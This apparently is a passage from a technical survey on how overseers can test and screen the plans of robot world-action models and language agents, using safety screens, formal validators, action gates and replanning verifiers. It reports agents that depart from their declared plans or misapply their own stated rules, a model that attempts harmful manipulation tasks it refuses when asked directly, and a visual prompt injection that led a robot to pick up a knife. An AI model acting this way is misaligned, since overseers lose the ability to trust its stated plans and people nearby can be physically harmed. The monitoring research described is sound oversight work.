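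This kind of dependence lets an overseer change the robot's movement by changing the predicted video, but small errors in the video can also ruin the movement. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmful errors were concentrated around the gripper and its contact with objects. Someone watching the video might see a mug move convincingly to a shelf and miss the few misplaced pixels that make the grasp fail. When the researchers trained the generators to preserve the details that AoE needs, success rose to as much as 47.0%.

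The second stage can also fail on its own. AoE never succeeded in a version of LIBERO with sensor noise in the images, even when given recorded futures. Replaying the recorded actions still worked 83.8% of the time. An overseer who approves a good video therefore still has to check the resulting actions.

### Joint models have a looser tie

A joint model generates its actions and a predicted future together, and training determines how much one influences the other. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of world action model in a single framework. In two matched pairs, the relevant difference was whether the model could use the generated future when producing actions. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the lighting, camera position, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks, access to the future raised success by 16.1 percentage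 points in one pair and 14.9 in the other. On a benchmark that resembled the training data, access lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points.

Because these were separately trained models, Tang and colleagues also edited the futures inside the two models that could read them. Each future had an earlier and a later part. One edit mixed up to 50% noise into both parts, which changed the actions by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. The other edit swapped the two parts. Under familiar conditions, the swap changed the actions by 2.3% to 2.4% and lowered success by 6 to 11 points. On LIBERO-Plus, it changed the actions by 12.8% to 14.4% and lowered success by 24 to 32 points.

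Tang and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the order of events in the imagined future and largely tolerate errors in its content. The swap is good evidence that the imagined future affects the actions. The noise result is harder to interpret. A joint model has to produce actions while its imagined future is still partly noise, so it may have learned to extract the content despite this kind of noise. A stronger test would substitute an equally sharp future in which the mug goes somewhere else.

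The results also affect where an overseer should test. An overseer who tests edits only in the kitchen where the robot trained might conclude that the video hardly matters, when it could matter a great deal in a new kitchen. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, cite evidence that the action part of a world action model relies on predicted futures more in some phases of a task than in others. The overseer should therefore test the mug robot's reach, grasp and placing separately. Li and colleagues also show that disturbed inputs can make a world action model's actions diverge from its imagined future, even when that future still looks plausible.

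### Fast-WAM does without an imagined future

Generating video slows a robot down. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the robot needs to generate it. The model learns to predict future video in training, but its action branch can never read the future frames. At run time, the model generates no future frames. Its video network processes the current image once, and the action branch works from the resulting features.

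The researchers compared Fast-WAM with three variants that used the same video network:

| Version | Predicts video in training | Imagines a future at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Without video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

On average, leaving out the imagined future made little difference, but leaving out the video training lowered success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting video helps mainly by teaching the network useful features. Results differed widely between tasks, however. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 93.5% of trials, compared with 51% for the joint version and 53.5% for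 the inverse-dynamics version. It was worse at moving a stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 70.5% of trials, compared with 83% and 87% respectively.

Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a block of actions, and the inverse-dynamics version took 810. If the mug robot takes ten actions a second and executes two from each plan, it needs a new plan every 200 milliseconds. Fast-WAM would barely keep up, and the inverse-dynamics version would have to plan well ahead or pause.

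Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found that Fast-WAM falls far behind in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained the models on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recorded robot runs in 564 scenes, and tested them in environments that the models had never seen:

| Test | Fast-WAM | Inverse dynamics | iWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated tasks | 9.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Three tasks on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

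Fast-WAM sometimes handled the wrong object or abandoned the right one after a missed grasp. When it had to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three.

With only 20 trials per task on the real robot, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The missing future probably doesn't explain the whole gap. π0.5, a robot model that generates no video, succeeded 65.0% of the time on the simulated tasks, although it had also learned from other robot data beforehand. On LIBERO-PRO, which makes smaller changes to familiar scenes, Fast-WAM was only 3 to 7 points behind the inverse-dynamics model, depending on their training.

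### When the action part learns to use a future

The third model in the table, iWAM, uses information about a possible future without generating that future. A video generator of this type turns each pattern of starting noise into one future over several passes. In training, iWAM's program works backwards from the future in a recorded run to the noise that would have produced it. It then makes a single pass from that noise, and the action branch learns to predict the recorded actions from the network's activations during the pass. At run time, the program draws random noise, makes one pass and acts. This takes about a sixth as long as the inverse-dynamics model.

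The action branch learned to use these activations only when they matched the recorded actions. When Kapoor and colleagues trained it with random noise on DROID, it succeeded less than 3% of the time on the simulated tasks. The noise might have represented grasping the handle while the recorded actions showed grasping the rim, so the branch had no consistent relationship to learn. On LIBERO-PRO, where the demonstrations are less varied, random noise worked about as well as matched noise. An action branch therefore seems most likely to ignore predicted futures if they often disagreed with the recorded actions during training.

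A network can also contain a forecast that barely affects its actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, found one inside Fast-WAM. Using probes, they could read information about upcoming changes in the scene from the deeper layers of its video network. They then erased the part of this information that the robot's state and the recorded action did not already explain. This changed Fast-WAM's actions less than drawing new random numbers did.

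The researchers then built a new model, RelayWAM, by adding a small set of layers to carry predictive information to the action branch. The same erasure clearly changed RelayWAM's actions. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus was 72.0%, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM. An overseer could train a probe to recover Fast-WAM's hidden forecast, which might predict events well, but this evidence suggests that editing the forecast would do little to change the robot's actions.

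### If cost favours models without imagined futures

An overseer of a robot that runs Fast-WAM has the planned actions but no predicted video. To see what the actions would lead to, the overseer needs a separate simulator, which makes its own errors. The robot also doesn't use the simulator's video to choose its actions, so an overseer who objects to what the video shows has to block the actions directly.

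With iWAM, the overseer could save the random noise behind each decision and have the network turn it into video only when needed, such as when the hand is near the stove. The network can produce a rough video in one step. Kapoor and colleagues gave such one-step videos to an inverse-dynamics model, which succeeded 92.5% of the time on the simulated tasks, so the videos contain much of what a robot needs to act. The overseer would still have to check that iWAM's own actions match the recovered video, for instance by swapping the noise and seeing whether the actions and video change together. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes another compromise, in which the action branch reads hidden states for future time steps that the program never turns into video.

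Predicting future frames doesn't always make a robot too slow to use. The model in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which denoises future frames and actions together, took second place in a contest of 100 simulated household tasks. It ran at more than two frames a second, where the contest required one, and fully completed 41.2% of its attempts in the official test. A robot slowed by such predictions may give its overseer more useful information, but only if tests show that its actions follow the future it predicts. Otherwise, an external simulator could provide a similar forecast without slowing the robot's control loop.

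### Language agents can state a plan without following it

Even when a language agent can see its plan as it chooses each action, nothing forces it to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found that agents often departed from their plans, using a rule-based verifier to determine which plans they had followed. The verifier removes anything in the plan that isn't an action, then matches each remaining step to the agent's actions using benchmark-specific rules.

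Agents kept the fewest plans when fixing software, at 12% to 25%, and the most on the web tasks of WebArena. Longer plans fared worse on WebArena too, though the fall was less steep than in the household tasks of ALFWorld:

| Model | Kept on WebArena, 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 69% | 64% | 45% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
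| Gemma 4 | 66% | 54% | 52% | 33% |

These percentages measure agreement between plan and actions, not dependence. An agent that has to put a mug on a shelf must find it, pick it up and carry it in that order, whatever its plan. Conversely, an agent that skips one step may still have relied heavily on its plan. To test for dependence, an overseer could run the same tasks with the plan hidden from the agent and score those runs against the plan too. If agents follow 60% of the plans they can see and 50% of the plans they can't, most of the agreement comes from the task. The overseer could also swap two steps in the plan that work in either order, such as washing the mug and clearing the shelf, and check whether the agent swaps them too.

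Developers can also make the actions depend on the plan by using an executor that gives the model one stored step at a time. If the overseer deletes a step, the model never receives it. The verifier doesn't score such runs, because the executor's records establish the order. This design doesn't guarantee how the agent carries out each step, so an agent with the step "take the mug to the shelf" can still choose to pass over the stove. Some executors also rewrite the remaining steps after each observation, so the overseer has to check every new version.

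Enforcing a plan need not make an agent less capable. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that moving from stated plans to executors built for particular kinds of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. Some of the ALFWorld gain may come from extra attempts, because the best executor there tries several plans separately and keeps the most promising run. A physical household robot can't discard failed attempts this way, because it can't always undo their effects, such as a broken mug.

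### Removing a plan from an agent's history

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested how much a plan still affects a language model several actions after the model wrote it. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks and asked it for a step-by-step plan before its second action. They then replayed each run with the same actions and observations, but without the request for a plan and the model's reply. Before each action, they compared the model's internal state in the two versions. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists of activations with and without the plan, the contrast is

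$$1-\cos(u,v)$$

A contrast of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. Before the plan appeared, the contrast was practically zero, as it should be. It was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta stress that this doesn't show that the model forgets its plan after one action. The replay without the plan still includes the thoughts that the model wrote before each earlier action, and these may repeat parts of the plan. The two histories also differ in length, which shifts the position of everything after the plan. Isolating the effect of the plan's content would require controls that the study lacks: filler text of the same length, a plan with its steps shuffled, and a plan in different words. The pattern also didn't hold in a small exploratory test with another model, Qwen3, where the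 contrast grew during the run and reached about 0.13.

The study also compared the model's internal states rather than its choices. The model responded in the replay without the plan, but the program discarded those responses. An overseer who repeats the test should keep them, because the share of steps where the two versions choose different actions measures dependence more directly. The overseer should also run the version with the plan twice to see how often the choice changes by chance.

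In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta deleted old messages from the agent's history, as developers do when a run becomes too long. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history and 22.0% after the deletions. When they kept the plan but deleted other old messages, it succeeded in 20.7%. Each condition had 150 runs, but the surviving records don't allow proper error estimates. Still, the plan alone clearly did not make up for the lost observations and actions. An overseer who reads only the plan is therefore likely to miss much of the information that the agent acts on.

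### Make sure the measurement isn't at fault

An agent can appear to ignore its plan because a program has misread the plan. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the decision each model wrote down with the move it then made. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself 26.4% of the time when a program searched the free text for the decision, but 0.7% of the time when the program read it from a labelled line. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. The models often discussed several moves before settling on one, and the program had picked the wrong one from the free text.

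These were single decisions that the models carried out immediately, so the low rates don't show that agents will follow an eight-step plan. But similar misreadings could make agents' longer plans look less reliable than they are. For example, the verifier in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* uses rules to match each declared step to the agent's actions, and it could misread a step. An overseer can reduce the problem by having the agent write each step in a fixed form, such as "place: mug, shelf", and checking a sample of the mismatches by hand.

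Wang also found a gap between the models' reasoning and their decisions. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and noted that it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it decided to call and did so. In a test of 150 hands, it misapplied its own rule in this way in 13.9% of decisions. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8%. A check that compares only the announced decision with the action would pass all these cases, because the model did what it had announced.

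## Screen the plan before it is carried out

If tests show that the mug robot moves as its plan describes, an overseer can prevent a bad movement by having a program reject the plan. The program can check whether the plan is feasible, safe, and consistent with the owner's instruction. A path through the side of a cupboard is infeasible. A path that carries a full mug over a laptop is feasible but unsafe. A path that lowers the mug into the bin is feasible and safe, but it isn't what the owner asked for.

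### Add noise to the plan and see whether it comes back

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, introduced a feasibility test that uses the planner's own network. Diffuser sometimes planned routes through the walls of a maze, and they wanted to detect such plans automatically. The test works like this:

1. Add random noise to the finished plan.
2. Let the planner's network remove the noise.
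3. Measure the distance between the original plan and the restored one.
4. Repeat with fresh noise several times and take the average.

The average is the restoration gap. For a plan $\tau$, noise of strength $\sigma$ and a random draw $\epsilon$, it is

$$\text{gap}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\,\lVert \tau-\text{restore}(\tau+\sigma\epsilon)\rVert_2\,\big]$$

Like Zhou and colleagues' replanning trigger, the test relies on the network having learned from feasible motions. The network restores a feasible plan to something close to the original, but it tends to change a plan that cuts through a wall into something else, such as a route around the wall. In the largest maze, the gap between the original and restored plans was larger for plans that passed through walls than for normal plans.

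The screen rejects any plan with a gap above a threshold. Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold keeps both kinds of error rare, but the proof assumes that the network's estimated corrections are small for every normal plan and sufficiently larger for every infeasible one. An overseer can't confirm this for plans nobody has seen, so it is safer to choose the threshold using plans already known to be feasible or infeasible.

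More noise reduces the margin that the proof requires, and the researchers used a noise level of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues' trigger stopped working under heavy noise, but it is based on single denoising passes, while the restoration gap compares whole plans. Heavy noise could still cause false alarms where there are several good routes. If a sound plan passes left of the sugar bowl and the network restores it as one that passes right, the gap will be large even though both plans are feasible.

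Lee and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the gap and used it to steer the planner towards plans with small gaps. They warn that errors in the predictor can push a plan in the wrong direction, and added a correction to limit this. An overseer should avoid screening plans with the same predictor that steers them, because steering favours any bad plan that the predictor wrongly rates as good.

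### Check a language agent's steps against written rules

A language agent's plan is a list of steps, so a program can check it against rules about what each step requires. Engineers often write such rules in PDDL, a language in which every action has preconditions and effects. For example, "place the mug on the shelf" might require that the robot is holding the mug and that the shelf has space. The program starts from the current situation, checks the first step's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next step. If the plan has no step for picking up the mug, the check fails at the placing step.

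*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test language models on 50 tasks. The models read each task in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL version determined whether their actions were valid. Ten tasks were impossible, and the models could answer that a task had no solution. In one impossible delivery task, for instance, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city.

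The agents recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. An overseer could therefore take such an agent seriously when it reported that a goal was impossible, but could infer very little from the existence of a plan.

Many plans for solvable tasks were invalid too. When the models wrote the whole plan in advance, 46% to 64% of their plans contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, depending on the prompting method. Asking the same model to review each action before execution barely helped. Invalid actions ended 66% of runs with this reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer also used so many turns that 15% of runs reached the turn limit, compared with 0.6% without it. It saw only the agent's own history and could not look up the current state.

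Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that a formal validator should intercept invalid actions instead. They did not test whether agents would recover after a rejection. They tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. These are old models without trained reasoning, so current agents probably fail less often. A validator is still worth having where the rules exist, since it takes little computation and doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement.

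But someone has to write those rules. *No Free Checker* points out that symbolic checks cover only what their hand-maintained descriptions include. If the kitchen's rules omit that liquid damages electronics, a plan to carry coffee over a laptop will pass.

### Train a screen on plans that caused harm

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a safety screen for a world action model that plans sixteen actions at a time, covering about a second. Recorded demonstrations contain few accidents, so the researchers altered good motions to cause them, for example by lowering the hand into the table or loosening the grip on a carried object. They ran the altered motions, mostly in simulation, and recorded what happened. A motion counted as risky if it led to an unintended contact, a dropped object, a violated motion limit or a danger such as a knife touching a hand, but not if it merely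 failed the task. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them risky.

They used the examples to train Safe-Guard, a small network separate from the robot's policy. It reads the current camera images, the position of the robot, all sixteen planned actions and an imagined picture of the scene after those actions. It gives each action a risk score $r_k$ and the whole block another score, $r_{\text{block}}$, for dangers that build up gradually, such as an object slipping out of the gripper. The final score is the highest of them all:

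$$\rho=\max\big(r_1,\dots,r_{16},\,r_{\text{block}}\big)$$

If $\rho$ reaches a threshold, the robot does not execute the block. The check adds 32 milliseconds to the 92 the policy takes to plan.

The researchers trained the same network with pictures from different sources to find out how much the imagined picture helps. The table shows balanced accuracy on plans that the policy proposed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of risky plans caught and the share of safe plans passed.

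| Source of the imagined picture | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.2% |
| The policy's ordinary prediction, not tied to the candidate actions | 81.1% |
| A separate world model, given the candidate actions | 83.0% |
| The policy's own video model, given the candidate actions | 85.3% |
| A much larger video model, given the candidate actions | 87.2% |
| A simulator | 89.9% |

Only 96 of these 1,600 plans were risky, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the order was the same on a larger set with 868 risky plans.

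The ordinary prediction adds little because it doesn't change with the plan under review. Suppose the robot can carry the mug well above the table or scrape it along the edge. If the video is the same for both plans, it can't be used to choose between them. It can even show the mug arriving safely when the candidate actions would knock it over. Shan and colleagues avoid this by fixing the candidate actions and generating only the video. Among 2,000 pairs of plans that started from the same situation, pairs whose generated pictures differed more also tended to differ more in their simulated outcomes (a rank correlation of 0.71).

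The picture was most useful for predicting drops. On the larger set, it raised balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 87.5% for objects losing their support, but only from 88.4% to 91.0% for contacts. The planned positions often already show that the arm will hit something, but not whether the grip will hold.

A general-purpose model with no such training did worse. On a separate test of 300 plans, Safe-Guard scored 94.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5%, or 81.0% when it also received the imagined pictures, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples. With the extra material, the general models took between 21 and 48 seconds per plan, far too long for a robot that replans every second. But a trained screen loses much of its advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where Safe-Guard scored 77.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.4%.

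### Expect most alarms to be false

Unsafe plans are usually rare, so most of a screen's alarms will be false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 plans are unsafe and the screen correctly classifies 85% of the unsafe plans and 85% of the safe ones. It catches 85 unsafe plans and misses 15, but it also rejects 1,485 safe ones, so only about one alarm in eighteen is correct.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how the errors split between missed unsafe plans and false alarms. On the policy's own proposals, Safe-Guard's 85.3% came from catching 74.0% of risky plans and passing 96.6% of safe ones. With 100 unsafe plans in 10,000, those rates would give 74 catches and about 340 false alarms. If both rates were 85%, there would be 1,485 false alarms, but 15 unsafe plans would get through instead of 26.

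Shan and colleagues counted what happened over 400 simulated trials, by replaying every proposed plan to see whether it would have caused harm:

| | Example with 85% accuracy on each group | Safe-Guard in 400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plans screened | 10,000 | 9,936 |
| Unsafe plans | 100 | 178 |
| Caught | 85 | 146 |
| Missed | 15 | 32 |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 520 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 5.4% | 21.9% |

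The screen was worth having even though nearly four out of five of its alarms were false. The share of trials with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 9.8%, and task success rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.8%. In a smaller experiment, rejecting the same proportion of plans at random reduced hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, compared with 10.0% for Safe-Guard. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right plans to reject rather than from making the robot pause more often.

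So many false alarms were tolerable because each one made the robot retreat for only about 1.4 seconds. If every alarm had shut down the robot and called its owner, 520 false alarms in 400 tasks would have made it unusable. The disruption caused by a rejection should determine the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30, the share of rejected plans rose from 3.1% to 9.8%, and the share of trials with a hazard fell from 12.5% to 5.6%.

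An overseer should also be wary of results from tests with an unusually high share of dangerous plans. In the 300-plan test, a third of the plans were hazardous. The chosen version of Safe-Guard caught 94 of those 100 plans and raised 10 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its alarms were real. If only one plan in a hundred were hazardous, fewer than one alarm in six would be real at the same error rates.

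### Decide where the gates go and what a rejection does

A screen can act before planning starts, before each action, or just before an irreversible step. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate at each of these points for robots controlled by a language model. A separate decision model receives the instruction, the current images and a written safety policy, and returns a safety score. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing robots in which a series of programs called guards reviews each action. An action manager decides after each action whether to continue the planned sequence or ask for a new plan.

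| Gate | What it reviews | What a rejection triggers |
|---|---|---|
| LEASH task gate | The instruction and the scene, before planning | The task ends |
| LEASH action gate | Each proposed action or longer skill | The planner looks again and proposes something else |
| LEASH commit gate | Opening the gripper or pouring, during a skill | The operation stays blocked, and the planner chooses a safer action or ends the task |
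| Safe-Guard | Each block of sixteen actions | The robot backs away, looks again and replans; three rejections in a row stop it |
| Inspect Robots guard | Each action just before execution | The trial ends; a guard can also modify the action and let it proceed |

The commit gate is necessary because the scene can change during a long skill. The action gate might approve "carry the mug to the shelf and release it" while the shelf is empty. If a cat has jumped onto the shelf by the time the mug arrives, the release needs another check.

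When a guard modifies an action, the robot does something that was never in its plan. The overseer should log both the planned action and the modified one. Otherwise, the guard's change will look like the planner's error in a test of whether the plan predicts behaviour.

Asking for a new plan after each rejection also gives bad plans more chances to pass. Suppose the planner keeps proposing unsafe plans and the screen catches 82% of them, as Safe-Guard did. If the screen's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three plans passes is $1-0.82^3$, or 45%. Repeated unsafe proposals are a concern because Shan and colleagues found that the policy often proposed a similar plan after a retreat. A limit on consecutive rejections reduces the risk.

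Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs of each. Their harm rate includes dangerous situations that caused no damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand:

| Model controlling the robot | Harm rate without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% |

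The gates added less than 2% to the running time for the first two models. However, LEASH also gives the planner the written safety policy, which the unprotected robots did not receive, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gates and how much from the policy. The task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and the planner refused the rest. On a physical robot with LEASH, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 runs each, but with so few runs the true rate of harm for any one of them could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

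### Check the instruction as well as the plan

A much simpler check is to ask, before the robot moves, whether it should do the task at all. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, had GPT-6 Astra control a small arm through Inspect Robots. The instructions were to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter and unlabelled vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials, never refusing, and completed it in four.

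Grover then gave the same model the instruction and the camera images from the start of each trial, and asked whether it would carry it out. The model declined all 15 requests and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. The images made no difference. While controlling the arm, the model had mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls. It seems to have recognised the danger when asked about it but rarely considered it while working out the next movement.

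Because the test had only 15 cases, the true share of such requests that the check stops could be as low as 80%. All the dangers were obvious from the words, and Grover ran the check on recorded images, not on a working robot. Adding the check is still practical for most systems because it takes one extra call per task.

But it has no access to the plan. "Put the mug on the shelf" is a harmless instruction, and the robot may still carry the mug over a laptop on the way. A check that runs only once also misses dangers that appear after the robot starts moving.

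Approving the instruction also doesn't show that the plan serves it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the user asked for the ketchup, but GPT-6.1 Sol picked up a knife because a tablet in the scene displayed a false instruction to do so. Screening each proposed action against the user's original request could catch this. If the model had picked up a harmless apple instead, a screening model trained only on accidents, such as Safe-Guard, would probably have let it pass, because Safe-Guard's training labels deliberately ignore task failure.

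When a language agent has a complete plan and formal rules, a validator can check whether the plan's final state satisfies the goal. This check matters because an executable plan can still miss the goal. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, 45% of one model's plans were executable, but only 25% reached the goal. The mug robot's eight-action plan is too short for this check, but a screen can still reject a reach towards the wrong object.

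### Harm beyond the horizon or outside the model

Some accidents begin with a plan that looks safe. The robot might put the mug down near the edge of the shelf, and the mug might fall after the plan has ended. In Shan and colleagues' 400 trials, 39 still had a hazard with Safe-Guard running. The screen had passed an unsafe block in 22 of these. In another 12, an earlier block led to a hazard that occurred only after that block's 0.96 seconds were over. In a separate run, 3 of 80 trials had hazards even with a perfect detector of harm within each block.

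Looking further ahead helps only if the predictions stay accurate. On the real robot, the imagined frames blurred beyond about 0.3 seconds, but they still helped somewhat. In 60 staged accidents, 6 hazards remained when the screen used the frames and 13 when it didn't. An overseer can also apply a stricter check at steps such as releasing the mug, which may be the robot's last chance to prevent a fall. LEASH does this for two kinds of operation, but its commit gate doesn't cover other dangers that arise in the middle of a long skill.

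A screen that shares a model with the planner can miss the same things the planner misses. If the video model never represents steam from a kettle, the robot may plan to reach through the steam, and the screen will receive a picture with no steam in it. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A separate world model might avoid it, but their separate model was less accurate and wasn't fully independent, because it started from a copy of the same video model.

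The screen can also miss kinds of accident that were absent from its training. When the researchers left one kind out of training at a time, Safe-Guard caught 61.3% of the omitted hazards on average. It caught only 44% of gradual slips when its training examples of lost support were early releases. An overseer should therefore keep some kinds of accident out of training and test on those, instead of testing only on new examples of familiar kinds.

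### Add hard limits on motion

Some limits don't require anyone to predict how an accident will happen. Leet and colleagues describe guards that keep commands within a robot's operating range and limit how far it can move in a single action. These guards can prevent sudden movements and damage to the robot, but they don't stop a slow, smooth movement that puts a screwdriver into a toaster. When Leet and colleagues tested six models, each refused an instruction to do this in at most 5% of trials.

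A control barrier function can keep a robot out of a forbidden region. Let $B(x)$ be the hand's distance from a hot stove minus a safety margin of 10 centimetres, where $x$ is the state of the robot. The hand is in the safe region while $B(x)$ is at least zero. The program permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dB}{dt}\ge -\alpha B(x)$$

When $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the hand may approach the stove at up to 40 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres outside the margin, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres outside. At the margin, it may not move any closer. If the planned approach is faster than the limit, the program overrides the planner.

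*No Free Checker* also describes checks on whether the robot can still stop. A vehicle may follow its intended path only while it has another path to safety. An arm working near a person may take an action only if it could stop before the person could come within its range. Because the robot always keeps a safe way out, these checks give some protection beyond the current plan. Stopping is better at preventing collisions than spills, though, and a robot that freezes while tipping a full mug may still pour coffee onto the laptop.

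The guarantees hold only if the program has an accurate account of how the robot moves, where the obstacles are and how fast people can approach. If a neural network approximates the barrier function, engineers have to verify the approximation separately. Reachability checks, which calculate everywhere the robot could end up, tend to be conservative and can reject safe plans.

Hard limits catch mostly contact hazards, while a learned screen also catches many losses of support. Shan and colleagues tested hard limits in the form of collision checks and motion limits, with exact information about every object in the simulation. At about the same rejection rate as Safe-Guard, these limits cut trials with a contact hazard from 52 to 11, but trials with lost support fell only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut contact hazards to 14 trials and lost support to 25. Using both left 36 hazardous trials,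 compared with 39 for Safe-Guard alone and 60 for the hard limits alone.

A real robot has to estimate the positions of objects from its cameras. In the 60 staged accidents on the physical arm, a collision check based on a depth camera left 19 hazards, compared with 43 without any screen and 6 with Safe-Guard. The collision check also raised false alarms in 9 of 60 harmless scenes, three times as many as Safe-Guard.

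## Check the plan against events and against its next version

A screen can only use what is known before the robot moves. Suppose the mug robot starts an approved plan to lift the mug, and the handle slips through the gripper. The remaining actions would move an empty gripper to the shelf. A program can catch this by comparing the camera image with the one the plan predicted. Once the robot makes its next plan, the program can also measure how far that plan departs from the last one.

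Comparing a plan with events requires an imagined future, and comparing it with its next version requires steps that both versions cover. Both comparisons have to work during the run, whereas researchers averaged the action-state consistency score over finished runs.

### FFDC: continue or replan

To decide when a robot should abandon a long plan, *When to Trust Imagination* adds a small network called FFDC (Future Forward Dynamics Causal Attention) to Motus, a world action model that in this version plans 64 actions at a time. At each check, FFDC receives four inputs:

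- the newest camera image
- the images that the plan predicted for the moments just before and just after this one
- the next stretch of planned actions
- the world action model's internal representation of the instruction

The output is a score between 0 and 1 for whether the coming actions are still likely to work. If the score is at least 0.5, the robot continues. Otherwise it drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one.

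The researchers trained FFDC on action sequences that they labelled valid or invalid. The valid ones came from demonstrations and successful runs. The invalid ones came from failed runs, or from demonstrations that the researchers had spoiled by swapping actions, reversing the gripper command, adding noise to the second half or shrinking the last few movements.

A check takes 0.015 seconds, because the program reuses its earlier computation on the plan and processes only the new image. A rival method, SGAC, has the model produce a new plan and compares the new actions with the old ones, which takes 1.9 seconds. A robot that takes ten actions a second would take nineteen in that time.

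The researchers compared these methods on 50 simulated RoboTwin tasks, with 100 runs of each. All the versions in this table use the same world action model:

| Method | Success, standard scenes | Success, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Execute all 64 actions without checking | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| Replan when compressed images differ too much | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Replan when pixels differ too much | 86.7% | 85.1% |
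| SGAC | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| FFDC | 88.9% | 88.2% |

Checks based on simple image similarity did worse than no check. A harmless deviation can change much of the image, while a small shift in the grip can ruin the next action but barely change the image. FFDC beat the similarity checks by 2 to 3 points, but its lead over not checking was only 1.4 points in standard scenes and 0.8 in randomised ones, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

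The gain was larger on a real two-armed robot. Across six tasks, FFDC succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% without checks, and added about two seconds to the average task. Replanning after every 16 actions took twice as long as FFDC and succeeded 65.8% of the time. The success rate for each task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per task, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

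In one simulated task, a robot had to hang up a mug. In the run the paper illustrates, it executed its first plan in full. Halfway through the second plan, the score fell below 0.5 and the robot replanned. It then completed the task with six actions of the third plan. A robot that continued with its second plan failed.

On the five hardest tasks, the full verifier reached 76.4%, compared with 71.6% without the predicted images and 72.4% without the camera image. Executing all 64 actions with no verifier reached 74.0%, so the verifier seemed to be no help when either input was missing. With 500 runs per version, differences of a few points are only suggestive.

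A low score is more informative to an overseer than a high one. The researchers matched about 2,000 runs with and without FFDC. The runs without it failed 77.8% of the time where FFDC would have replanned, and still failed 31.6% of the time where it would have continued. The researchers acknowledge that the network may also miss kinds of trouble that its training examples didn't include.

Some problems don't appear in images. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes FAWAM, a model that predicts the forces on the robot's hand. A mug starting to slip might cause an unexpected force before the camera shows any movement.

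### FAVOR: keep the predicted frames as reference points

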